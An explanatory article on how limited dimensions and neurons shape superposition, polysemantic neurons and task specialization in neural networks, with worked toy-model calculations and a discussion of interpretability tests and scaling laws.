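# How Limited Capacity Makes Neural Networks Divide Work Among Neurons, Heads and Experts, and What This Means for Interpretability

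## What does it mean for a network to divide a task among its parts?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers using many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The output of this function is the neuron's activation on that input. A common function is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters.

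If different groups of neurons end up handling different pieces of a task, training produced that division. Nobody assigned the pieces in advance, so researchers have to discover the division afterwards.

Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, built small networks for a task with two sub-tasks, identifying a shape on a grid and reporting its location. In some networks, every hidden neuron (one between input and output) connected to every output. In others, one group of hidden neurons connected to the "what" outputs and another group to the "where" outputs. Splitting the neurons this way improved performance only under some circumstances. When both groups had enough resources, the split networks developed more efficient internal representations.

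Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, trained three sub-networks without assigning them sub-tasks. The images showed nine objects in nine places, and a label indicated whether the system should identify the object ("what") or its location ("where"). The sub-networks had 36, 18 and no hidden neurons, and the training rule made them compete for examples. Training always led one of the larger sub-networks to learn "what" and the one without hidden neurons to learn "where", which was easy enough for it on these images. One larger sub-network could instead have learned both sub-tasks, or the two larger ones could have learned one each.

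### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

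Two kinds of layer write to the stream. An attention layer consists of attention heads that run in parallel, each copying information from the stream at one token position to the stream at another. A feed-forward layer (also called an MLP layer) processes each position separately and contains neurons of the kind described above.

A dense network uses all its parameters on every input. A mixture-of-experts model replaces most of its feed-forward layers with sets of smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. These sets have grown large, and *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 experts for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2. The part of a network that does a given job might be a neuron, a group of neurons, a head or an expert, and what is true of one kind of part need not be true of another.

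### Which resource is short?

A network has several limited resources. One is dimensions, the length of the list of numbers that a layer or the residual stream holds. The properties of the input that a network represents must share these dimensions, and *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) shows that their shares cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. Transformers put heavy demand on the residual stream's dimensions, because a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have 100 neurons for every dimension through which they can pass on results. A single attention head has even fewer dimensions to work with, often 64 or 128.

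Neurons are a separate resource because they limit how much a layer can compute, rather than how much information it can carry. Connections between groups of neurons limit how much of one group's output another group can use. The number of parameters used per token largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires.

Designers can set these quantities almost independently. *Kimi K3*, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them, just under 4%, on any one token. Its attention layers are 7,168 dimensions wide, and its router picks 16 of 896 experts. When it was released in July 2026, it was the largest model with downloadable weights, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Its November successor, K3.1 Pro, also limits how many other positions a token position can draw on. The limit is 2,048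 in 24 of the 93 layers, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

A claim about a network's "capacity" is therefore meaningless unless we specify the resource. For example, Kimi K3 has 27 times the capacity of a dense model that uses 104 billion parameters per token if we count stored parameters, but the same capacity if we count parameters used per token.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes seven quantities that researchers call capacity, some of which behave very differently. The number of dimensions limits what a layer can store only if precision is also limited, since a single number with unlimited decimal places could encode a whole book. The number of dimensions needed to store *d* yes-or-no features grows only with the logarithm of *d*, but for certain families of logical tasks, the width that a network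 of fixed depth needs to compute *d* such features grows at least as fast as √(*d* log *d*). Multiplying the number of features by a hundred increases the storage requirement by a fixed amount, but increases the computing requirement more than tenfold. A layer can therefore have enough dimensions to store features that it has too few neurons to compute.

The central puzzle is that a shortage of neurons can lead a network either to mix tasks within a neuron or to divide them between groups of neurons. If ten hidden neurons must keep track of nine objects and nine places, some neuron has to serve more than one purpose. But suppose the ten neurons form two groups of five, and the full task takes more than five neurons. Neither group can do everything, so one solution is for one group to handle "what" and the other "where". Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules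 under resource constraints*, saw something similar in small networks made of two groups of neurons, both of which received images of two handwritten digits. The groups specialized when they became so small that a single group could no longer recognize both digits.

Both outcomes can occur in the same network. In the ten-neuron example, each group could have one job while each of its neurons handles several objects or several places. Whether a network "specializes" under scarcity depends on which parts one examines as well as on what is scarce.

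### Features, and why a mixed neuron proves little

We can describe what a neuron does in terms of the features it responds to. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". This definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three possible definitions without committing to any, though it was written with one in mind, that a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. The paper models each feature as a direction in the space of activations. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂, and their directions are *W*₁ and *W*₂, the layer's activations are *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂.

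A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Polysemantic neurons are common in trained networks. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total.

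The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. At most *m* directions can be mutually perpendicular in *m* dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap. This causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, as an example with two neurons shows. One feature is "the object is a cup" and the other is "the object is on the left". In the aligned layout, each feature has its own neuron. The rotated layout turns both feature directions by 45°, so "cup" points along (0.71, 0.71) and "left" along (−0.71, 0.71).

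| Input | Aligned: neuron 1, neuron 2 | Rotated: neuron 1, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cup, not on the left | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Another object, on the left | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Cup, on the left | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

After the rotation, both neurons respond to both features, so anyone who inspected them one at a time would call them polysemantic. But the two feature directions are still perpendicular, so each feature can be read without interference. Multiplying each activation by 0.71 and adding the results gives the value of "cup", which is 1 in the first and third rows and 0 in the second. Two dimensions are enough for two features. When three features share the same two dimensions, with directions 120° apart, reading one while only another is active gives −0.5 instead of 0. No rotation can remove that error, because rotation leaves the angles between directions unchanged.

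Rotating the whole residual stream leaves a model's behavior unchanged if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match. The axes of such a space have no special status, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that there is no reason to expect features to line up with them. In a feed-forward layer, however, a ReLU would turn the −0.71 in the table into 0 and spoil the clean readout. This encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

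Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Training may stop at a good but untidy solution, or two features may occur together so often that one neuron serves for both. Sometimes the computation itself calls for mixing. For example, a small network can multiply *x* by *y* by computing (*x* + *y*)² and (*x* − *y*)² and taking a quarter of the difference. Its neurons then respond to both *x* and *y*, even though the problem has only two dimensions. The essay offers the judgment that superposition probably still accounts for a substantial fraction of real cases, but according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. They also cite a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction look about as coherent to people as those that most strongly activate a real neuron. Judging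 a neuron by eye is therefore weak evidence of whether it has one meaning or several.

If neurons are the wrong units, researchers can look for the feature directions themselves, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network trained on the recorded activations of a layer. It turns each set of activations into a much longer list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original as a sum of learned directions weighted by those coefficients. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few nonzero coefficients. The learned directions form a dictionary, but each entry is only a candidate feature, because the researcher chooses the dictionary's size and the method may split one of the network's features across several entries. Shi and colleagues report a test in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close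 to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### Wiring and function

People often confuse structural modularity with functional specialization when they describe groups of neurons. Structural modularity is the degree to which connections are denser within groups than between them, and it can be measured from a wiring diagram alone. Functional specialization is the degree to which a group does one sub-task and not others, and measuring it requires observing the network as it runs.

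Béna and Goodman measure structure with a standard quantity called *Q*. For two equal groups with full connections inside each group and a fraction *p* of the possible connections between them, *Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*)). It ranges from 0, when everything connects to everything, to ½, when no connections link the groups. *Q* depends only on the connections, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the groups do different work. Two hidden groups with very few connections between them might each learn both "what" and "where", and a network without visible groups might contain scattered neurons that deal only with "where". In Béna and Goodman's experiments, specialization stayed weak even at values of *Q* above 0.4.

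### Three tests of specialization, and what they miss

Béna and Goodman use three tests to tell what a group does in their two-digit networks, and researchers use versions of all three on much larger models.

*Reading a sub-task out.* They freeze the trained network and train a separate small network, called a probe, to identify one of the digits from one group's activity alone.

*Ablation.* They train a single readout on both groups, switch one group off, and record which digit the readout can no longer name.

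The correlation measure compares a group's activity on pairs of inputs that share one digit and differ in the other. If the activity is more alike than it is across pairs in general, the group tracks the shared digit.

All three tests use the same score. Suppose a probe on group A correctly identifies the first digit 91% of the time and the second 28% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, these become 0.9 and 0.2, and the difference, 0.7, is how far group A leans toward the first digit. The network scores 0.7 if group B leans equally far toward the second digit, and 0 if the probe on each group identifies both digits equally well. The three tests gave broadly similar results in these small networks, which is some evidence that they measure a real property.

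A probe can show that a part of the network contains information, but the network may not use it. Simple probes can read many properties of the input even from networks with random, untrained weights. If a linear probe, the simplest kind, fails, the information may still be present, because a ReLU can separate overlapping features that no linear probe can.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a part, but it can miss a part that has a backup. If either of two groups can name the digit, switching off one changes little. Neuroscientists have long known that studies of single lesions can mislead in this way. The effect of ablation can also vary with the size of the model. Shi and colleagues report that when Gurnee and colleagues switched off a single neuron that detects French text, the model's error rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

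Correlation is the weakest of the three as evidence about causes. A car's speedometer tracks its speed but has no effect on it. Variables are also often correlated with each other. If cups usually stand on the left, a group that responds to cups will also appear to respond to the left side.

All three tests detect only what the experimenter thought to look for, in parts the experimenter chose beforehand. When Béna and Goodman gave each group its own output and let the more confident group answer, in many networks one group came to make the decisions while the other supplied it with context. This is arguably a division of labor, but the specialization score fell because the deciding group could name both digits.

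## When a layer has too few dimensions, which features get one to themselves?

Researchers who test a trained network have to guess which features it represents. To avoid guessing, they can invent the features, train a very small network on them, and check how the network represents each one. Much of the theory of superposition comes from networks like this. Training either leaves a feature out, gives it a direction that overlaps with other features' directions, or gives it a dimension of its own. The outcome depends mainly on how heavily the loss penalizes errors on the feature and how rarely the feature occurs.

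### The toy model

The input to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues is a list of *n* numbers, each the strength of one feature. Independently of the others, each feature is absent (zero) with some fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Features that are usually absent are called sparse.

The network multiplies this list by a matrix of weights *W* to get a shorter list of *m* numbers, *h* = *Wx*. This is the narrow layer. Column *i* of the matrix is the direction *w*ᵢ that represents feature *i*. The network then tries to recover the original list from the short one, using the same weights:

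*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

To read feature *i*, in other words, it measures how far *h* points along *w*ᵢ, adds an adjustable number *b*ᵢ (the bias), and applies the ReLU. Training minimizes the squared errors, each multiplied by an importance *I*ᵢ that the experimenter sets:

*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

Importance stands in for how much a real network's performance would suffer if it lost the feature.

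In one experiment, a network had to represent 20 features in 5 dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before it. When every feature was always present, the five most important features got perpendicular directions and the other fifteen got none. A network without the ReLU does this no matter how sparse the features are. With the ReLU, directions began to overlap as the features became sparser, starting with the less important features and only gradually reaching the most important ones. The overlapping features first formed pairs with exactly opposite directions, then more complicated arrangements as sparsity increased further.

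### Why rare features can share a dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension, so *h* is a single number. Shi and colleagues work it out for features that are on (1) or off (0), each on with probability *p*. If the features have opposite directions, 1 and −1, then *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the network reads the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*).

If only the first feature is on, *h* is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is on, *h* is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1, also correct. The code fails only when both are on, because *h* is then 0 and both readings are 0. That happens with probability *p*² and produces two errors, so the average loss is 2*p*². Giving the first feature the whole dimension and always reading the second as absent would instead give an average loss of *p*.

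| How often each feature is on | Loss if they share | Loss if one is left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 1 time in 100 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The ReLU is essential here because without it, the network would output −1 for the second feature whenever only the first was on. That would be an error on nearly every input with any feature on. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout of this code explains only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are.

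The same calculation can include importance. Suppose errors on the second feature count *V* times as much as errors on the first. The expected loss is *Vp* if the layer leaves out the second feature, *p* if it leaves out the first, and (1 + *V*)*p*² if the two share the dimension. Sharing then gives the lowest loss when *V* is between *p*/(1 − *p*) and (1 − *p*)/*p*. If each feature is on 10% of the time, that range runs from 0.11 to 9. Below that range the first feature gets the dimension to itself, and above it the second does. If each feature is on half the time, the range shrinks to the single point *V* = 1.

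A phase diagram maps these outcomes, with importance on one axis and sparsity on the other. It is named after the diagrams that show when water is ice, liquid or steam. Elhage and colleagues made one experimentally by varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the features' frequency from always to one time in a hundred. They trained ten networks at each point and discarded the worst. The same three regions appeared, with sharp boundaries. The shared region is somewhat wider than in the on-off calculation, because features of varying strength cause less error when both are active.

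In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without the bias, and described a fourth region, which he called the "confused feature" regime. When both features are common and important, the best weights are nearly equal, at about 0.71 each. The network then stores roughly the sum of the features and outputs the same value for both.

Features that share a dimension interfere with each other when they are present together, which happens less often if they are rare or if they tend to occur separately. In other experiments by Elhage and colleagues, features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions. Features that always occurred together, as fur, ears and eyes might in pictures of animals, got perpendicular directions if there was room. If there wasn't, the network stored a single combination of them and lost the differences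 between them.

### Ten thousand identical features

When there are only a few features, their exact arrangement matters a lot. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of network on 10,000 features, with an average of 50 present in each input. All features were equally important and, in the main experiment, equally frequent.

In narrow layers, training gave some of the identical features substantial directions and others almost none. The first group grew as the researchers widened the layer, and even in the narrowest layers it contained more features than there were dimensions. Beyond a critical width, every feature had a direction. There was no width at which some features got dimensions to themselves while the rest got none. So a shortage of dimensions does not by itself produce dedicated dimensions, at least when features are this sparse and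 nothing distinguishes them.

The critical width comes from comparing two costs. Leaving a feature out costs the same whatever the width. Storing it costs less in a wider layer, because interference falls roughly in proportion to 1/*m*. If *E* features are present on average, the two costs become comparable at a width of about

*E* log(*n*/*E*)

up to a constant factor. For 50 present features out of 10,000, the formula gives 265. For 50 out of a million it gives 495, so a hundredfold increase in the number of features less than doubles the width required. The number that are present at once matters far more. When some features were more frequent than others, the frequent ones got directions first and took up more space.

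Many features of text are extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that a language model may store information about people who are mentioned less than once in a million tokens, which would make it very useful for features to share dimensions in such models.

### Dimensions as a budget

The phase diagrams show where the boundaries are, but a general rule would have to explain why they are there. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues derived one in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, by treating dimensions as a budget that training spends on features. They define the feature capacity of feature *i* as

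*C*ᵢ = |*w*ᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator includes feature *i* itself, which contributes |*w*ᵢ|⁴. If *w*ᵢ is perpendicular to every other direction, all the other terms are zero and *C*ᵢ is 1. Any overlap makes the denominator larger and *C*ᵢ smaller. If a feature has no direction, its *C*ᵢ is counted as 0. In a pair of opposite directions of equal length, each feature has *C*ᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = ½. For three directions of equal length 120° apart in a plane, each has *C*ᵢ = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔.

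Elhage and colleagues had defined the same quantity in a slightly different form. When they trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions including ½, ⅔, ¾ and ⅖. These correspond to features arranged as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra (four features in three dimensions) and pentagons (five in two).

To see why the capacities in a layer with *D* dimensions cannot add up to more than *D*, let *M* be the sum of the matrices *w*ⱼ*w*ⱼᵀ over all features. The denominator of *C*ᵢ is then *w*ᵢᵀ*Mw*ᵢ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

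*C*ᵢ ≤ *w*ᵢᵀ*M*⁻¹*w*ᵢ

The right-hand sides add up to the trace of *M*⁻¹*M*, which is *D*. If the directions don't span the whole layer, the total is smaller. A layer can also leave some of its capacity unused. For example, two directions of equal length at 60° in a plane have a capacity of 0.8 each, so 0.4 of a dimension goes unused.

Suppose that extra capacity for a feature never increases the loss. The best arrangement then uses all the available capacity, and how it divides that capacity depends on each feature's marginal benefit, the rate at which the loss falls as the feature gets slightly more capacity. Suppose two features each have more than 0 but less than 1 dimension, with marginal benefits of 5 and 3. Moving 0.01 of a dimension from the second feature to the first lowers the loss by about 0.02 overall, because the first feature's gain reduces it by about 0.05 and the second's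 loss of capacity adds about 0.03. The original division was therefore not the best one.

At the optimum, therefore, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit from capacity. The marginal benefit may be higher for a feature that has a whole dimension, since its capacity cannot exceed 1, and lower for a feature that has no capacity.

Whether any features share a dimension also depends on how the marginal benefit of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. If the benefit falls (diminishing returns), the first tenth of a dimension is worth more than the last, so it helps to spread capacity over many features. If it rises (increasing returns), an even split between two features is unstable. Any small transfer makes further capacity more useful to the feature that gained and less useful to the one that lost, so continuing the transfer keeps lowering the loss until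 one feature has a whole dimension or the other has nothing.

The argument holds for any definition of capacity under which more capacity never worsens performance and, for each possible division of the budget, some set of weights achieves it. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applies a similar budget to neurons in larger networks.

### Six features and three neurons

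To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues turned to a task simple enough to solve exactly. The network receives six independent features and has to compute

*y* = *v*₁*x*₁² + *v*₂*x*₂² + … + *v*₆*x*₆²

where *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. It has three neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features. The output is the total of the three squares plus a constant. In this model every neuron is one dimension, so *D* = 3 counts both. The task also differs from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, because the network has to compute something from the features instead of just storing them.

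A neuron that handles a single feature can compute its output without error. If it handles two, it computes something like (*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = *x*₁² + *x*₂² + 2*x*₁*x*₂, where the last term is an error that is zero unless both features are present.

The relevant measure of sparsity is kurtosis, *k*. For a feature *x* with mean 0 and variance 1, *k* is the average of *x*⁴. It is high when the feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. For example, a feature that is nonzero one time in nine, when it is equally likely to be 3 or −3, has *k* = 81/9 = 9. More generally, a feature that is nonzero with probability *p*, when it is equally likely to be *a* or −*a*, has *k* = 1/*p*. A normally distributed feature has *k* = 3.

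Write *n*ᵢ for |*w*ᵢ|², the squared length of feature *i*'s direction. With the best constant, the average loss is

*L* = (*k* − 1) Σ (*n*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σ *n*ᵢ² (1/*C*ᵢ − 1)

The first sum is the penalty for giving *x*ᵢ² the wrong weight in the output, and the second is the penalty for the unwanted products. Raising *k* increases the first penalty relative to the second, which favors storing more features despite the interference.

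If every direction has the best length for its capacity, the marginal benefit of capacity for feature *i* is

2 × [ (*k* − 1)*v*ᵢ / (2 + (*k* − 3)*C*ᵢ) ]²

When *k* is greater than 3, the denominator grows with *C*ᵢ, so the marginal benefit of capacity falls as a feature gets more of it. When *k* is less than 3, the denominator shrinks and the marginal benefit rises. When *k* is exactly 3, the marginal benefit stays constant. We can check this by calculating the loss for six features of importance 1 under two arrangements.

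| Kurtosis | How often each feature is nonzero | Loss if all six share equally | Loss if three get a neuron each and three get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 time in 9 | 9.6 | 24 |
| 3 | 1 time in 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 time in 2 | 4 | 3 |

Next, let one feature have importance *V* while the other five keep importance 1. At *k* = 9, the expression in square brackets simplifies to 4*v*ᵢ/(1 + 3*C*ᵢ), and two features have equal marginal benefits when this expression has the same value for both.

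If the odd feature is left out, the other five share three dimensions, so each gets 0.6 and has a bracket of 4/2.8 = 1.43. The odd feature has zero capacity, so its bracket is 4*V*. It stays out as long as 4*V* is below 1.43, which means *V* is below 0.36.

At the other extreme, the odd feature has a dimension of its own and the other five divide the remaining two, getting 0.4 each. The odd feature's bracket is then 4*V*/4 = *V*, and each of the others' is 4/2.2 = 1.82, so the odd feature keeps its own dimension as long as *V* is above 1.82. Between the two extremes, it shares dimensions with the others, and its capacity is 5*V*/(5 + *V*) − ⅓.

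| Importance *V* of the odd feature | Its capacity | Capacity of each of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 |

At *k* = 3, the bracket equals *v*ᵢ, and there is no middle range. The odd feature gets nothing if *V* is below 1 and a whole dimension if *V* is above 1. Every way of dividing the remaining capacity among the five equal features then gives the same loss. For *k* below 3, these divisions no longer give the same loss, and the three most important features get a neuron each.

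### How far the rule carries over

The equal-marginal-benefit condition is general, but the numbers are specific to this model. Sparsity affects sharing only indirectly, through the kurtosis *k*. If a feature's nonzero values are spread evenly over a range, *k* is 9/(5*p*), and sharing becomes beneficial once the feature is zero more than 40% of the time, compared with two thirds of the time for nonzero values of a fixed size. A feature that is never exactly zero can also have a kurtosis above 3 if it is usually tiny and occasionally huge.

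Scherlis and colleagues also trained networks with other activation functions, including the ReLU, and got phase diagrams with the same general shape. In these diagrams, a common feature jumps from having no dimension to having a whole one, while a rare feature moves gradually between the two by sharing dimensions with other features.

Important features generally get their own dimensions in these models, but how important a feature must be differs from one model to another. In the six-feature task, a feature 2.5 times as important as the others gets its own dimension, however rare the features are. In the on-off example with two features, the required importance rises without limit as the features become rarer. When Scherlis and colleagues put six features into three dimensions in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, some features shared dimensions even though they were orders of magnitude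 more important than any other. This did not happen with six features in five dimensions.

### Which features interfere with which?

A feature's capacity shows how much it overlaps with other features, but not which ones. Scherlis and colleagues proved that when the capacities of all the features add up to the number of dimensions in the layer, the features fall into blocks. Each block occupies its own set of dimensions, perpendicular to those of every other block, so only features in the same block can interfere with one another. The capacities within a block add up to the number of dimensions it occupies, so their sum is always a whole number.

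A feature with its own dimension is a block of one. An opposite pair is a block of two features in one dimension, and a triangle is a block of three features in two dimensions. Most arrangements in Elhage and colleagues' toy model consist of many small blocks like these.

In the six-feature task, by contrast, all the features have to form a single block at *V* = 1.5. The table above shows one feature with a capacity of 0.82 and five with 0.44 each, and these add up to a whole number, 3, only when all six are included. At *V* = 2, the feature that had 0.82 splits off, leaving the other five in a block of two dimensions.

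How features share dimensions affects how hard the neurons are to interpret. If the features form opposite pairs, some rotation of the layer gives each pair its own neuron, and no neuron then mixes more than two features. If the features form one large block, they spread over many neurons under any rotation. Two layers with the same number of features and dimensions can therefore differ a lot in how polysemantic their neurons are.

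Training may not find the helpful rotation. The narrow layer in the toy model has no activation function, so nothing ties its features to individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network to compute the absolute values of 100 features with a hidden layer of 40 ReLU neurons. When the features were common, each neuron represented one feature. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to remain monosemantic, while some other neurons became highly polysemantic.

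Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight on one main feature and small weights on several others. Anyone who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would see the main feature and conclude that the neuron was monosemantic.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

In the cases so far, features share dimensions because there are too few for each to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues found in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that features can also end up on the same neuron when there are plenty of neurons for all of them.

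Their network resembles the toy model, with two changes. It has at least as many neurons as features, and training adds a penalty on the total size of the activations. Every input contains exactly one feature. The weights start out random, so each feature happens to be connected slightly more strongly to one neuron than to the others. The penalty shrinks all of a feature's connections at the same rate, while the pressure to represent the feature strengthens the larger connections more. The weaker connections shrink to zero one after another until a single neuron represents the feature.

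Two features that start out with the same strongest neuron may both stay on it, depending on the signs of their weights. If the signs match, the features interfere, and training pushes one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the neuron is positive for one feature and negative for the other, so the ReLU in the readout removes the interference completely and training does not push them apart.

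Among *n* features, about *n*²/2 pairs could have such an accident. The two features in a pair have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of neurons, and opposite signs half the time, so the expected number of shared neurons is roughly *n*²/(4*m*). For 256 features, this gives 64 with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096, and the counts in trained networks matched the formula closely. The network would need more than 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number below one.

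Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity and show that noise in the neurons' activations can also cause it. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) treats it as complementary to the capacity account, because training can settle stably on a shared neuron even when performance doesn't require sharing.

The effect is easier to get because each input contains only one feature. If the two features on a neuron sometimes appeared together, the network would make errors on those inputs, which would create pressure during training to separate them. It isn't known how strong that pressure would have to be. In real data, most pairs of unrelated features probably appear together very rarely, so assuming one feature per input is less artificial than it looks.

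### From "polysemantic" to "short of capacity"

A polysemantic neuron may therefore reflect a shortage of dimensions, an accident of the starting weights, or a harmless rotation of perpendicular features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* mentions that noise deliberately added during training, such as randomly switching off neurons, may also be a cause because it encourages redundant representations. Some neurons in language models may not be polysemantic in the intended sense. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points to neurons that respond to a single word form in all its senses, as a neuron for "bank" might respond to both rivers and money.

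If feature directions overlap, they can't simply be a rotation of the neuron directions, but the overlap doesn't prove that the layer has too few dimensions. For example, in the network of Lecomte and colleagues, two features that share a neuron have exactly opposite directions, like an opposite pair in the toy model, and each has a feature capacity of ½.

A layer whose features share neurons because it is short of dimensions should be using nearly all of them, while a layer whose features share by accident can leave many unused. With 256 features, 256 neurons and about 64 pairs of features that share a neuron by accident, the feature capacities add up to only about 192, so about a quarter of the layer's capacity is unused. This comparison requires a complete list of features, which researchers have for toy models but not for language models.

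Finding fewer polysemantic neurons in wider networks would be only weak evidence of a shortage, because the number of accidental pairs also falls in proportion to 1/*m*. Retraining from different random weights is more informative. Accidental pairs should change from one run to the next, whereas Elhage and colleagues found that, under a shortage, correlations between features strongly influence which ones end up together. But retraining can't distinguish the two explanations for unrelated features of similar importance and frequency, because these have no fixed partners in either case.

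Changing how a network is initialized and trained can also show that it didn't need its polysemantic neurons. In a comment published with the toy model, Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer describe small networks that had enough neurons to avoid polysemanticity entirely but tended to develop some polysemantic neurons anyway. A different initialization and training method made the networks monosemantic, in at least some limiting cases with no apparent loss of performance.

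## How does a network share out its neurons as it grows?

If the list of useful features were fixed, a large enough network would have a neuron for each. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) describes small networks trained on a task with 512 features. Networks with more neurons had more monosemantic neurons. The more monosemantic networks performed better than the more polysemantic ones above 512 neurons, and worse below 512.

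Language has no such fixed list, so the effect of growth depends on how training uses the extra neurons. They could improve sub-tasks that the network already performs, or perform new ones.

### Better at old sub-tasks, or new sub-tasks?

In *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) first trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on a single task, computing *x*² from *x*. Training minimized the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, so neurons that did too little to reduce the error became inactive. Song and colleagues counted a neuron as allocated to the task if the variance of its activation across inputs was above 0.001. When they made the error count for more relative to the penalty, the network used more neurons. The error was roughly proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of allocated neurons.

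Song and colleagues then gave the network two inputs and trained it to output the square of each. In one set of runs, errors on the first square counted three times as much as errors on the second. They counted each active neuron toward the input it had nonzero weights from. No neuron served both inputs, perhaps because the network was so large for such a simple task. The first square got about 2.35 times as many neurons as the second, and this ratio stayed nearly constant as the total number of allocated neurons grew.

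If the ratio is constant, the total error also falls as 1/*N*, because doubling *N* doubles the neurons for each square and halves both errors. The ratio is constant because, at the optimum, the marginal benefit of a neuron is the same for both squares. If the weighted errors are *a*/*n*₁ and *b*/*n*₂, this means *a*/*n*₁² = *b*/*n*₂², so the best ratio *n*₁/*n*₂ is √(*a*/*b*) for any number of neurons. For errors weighted 3 to 1 this gives 1.73 rather than 2.35, so the argument explains why the ratio is constant but not its value.

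The network in these experiments always had 1,000 neurons. Song and colleagues increased the number in use by changing the penalty. They hypothesize that the ratios also stay constant when a network gets wider, and they call this homogeneous growth.

Song and colleagues use it to explain a scaling law, the regular way in which a language model's loss falls as the model grows. The loss is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that comes next. They assume that the number of neurons allocated to each sub-task and the depth of the network both grow in proportion to width. The number of parameters then grows as *N*³, so a loss proportional to 1/*N* falls as the number of parameters to the power −1/3. Hoffmann and colleagues measured an exponent of −0.34 on the Chinchilla language models in 2022. Song and colleagues admit that the agreement could be pure coincidence.

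*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a larger network uses its extra parameters to learn rarer skills and gives no more of them to the common ones. In this model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, every skill takes the same number *C* of parameters, and training acquires the most frequently used skills first. A network with *P* parameters therefore has the *P*/*C* most used skills. If the *k*-th most used skill is used with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), the loss due to missing skills falls as 1/*P*^α.

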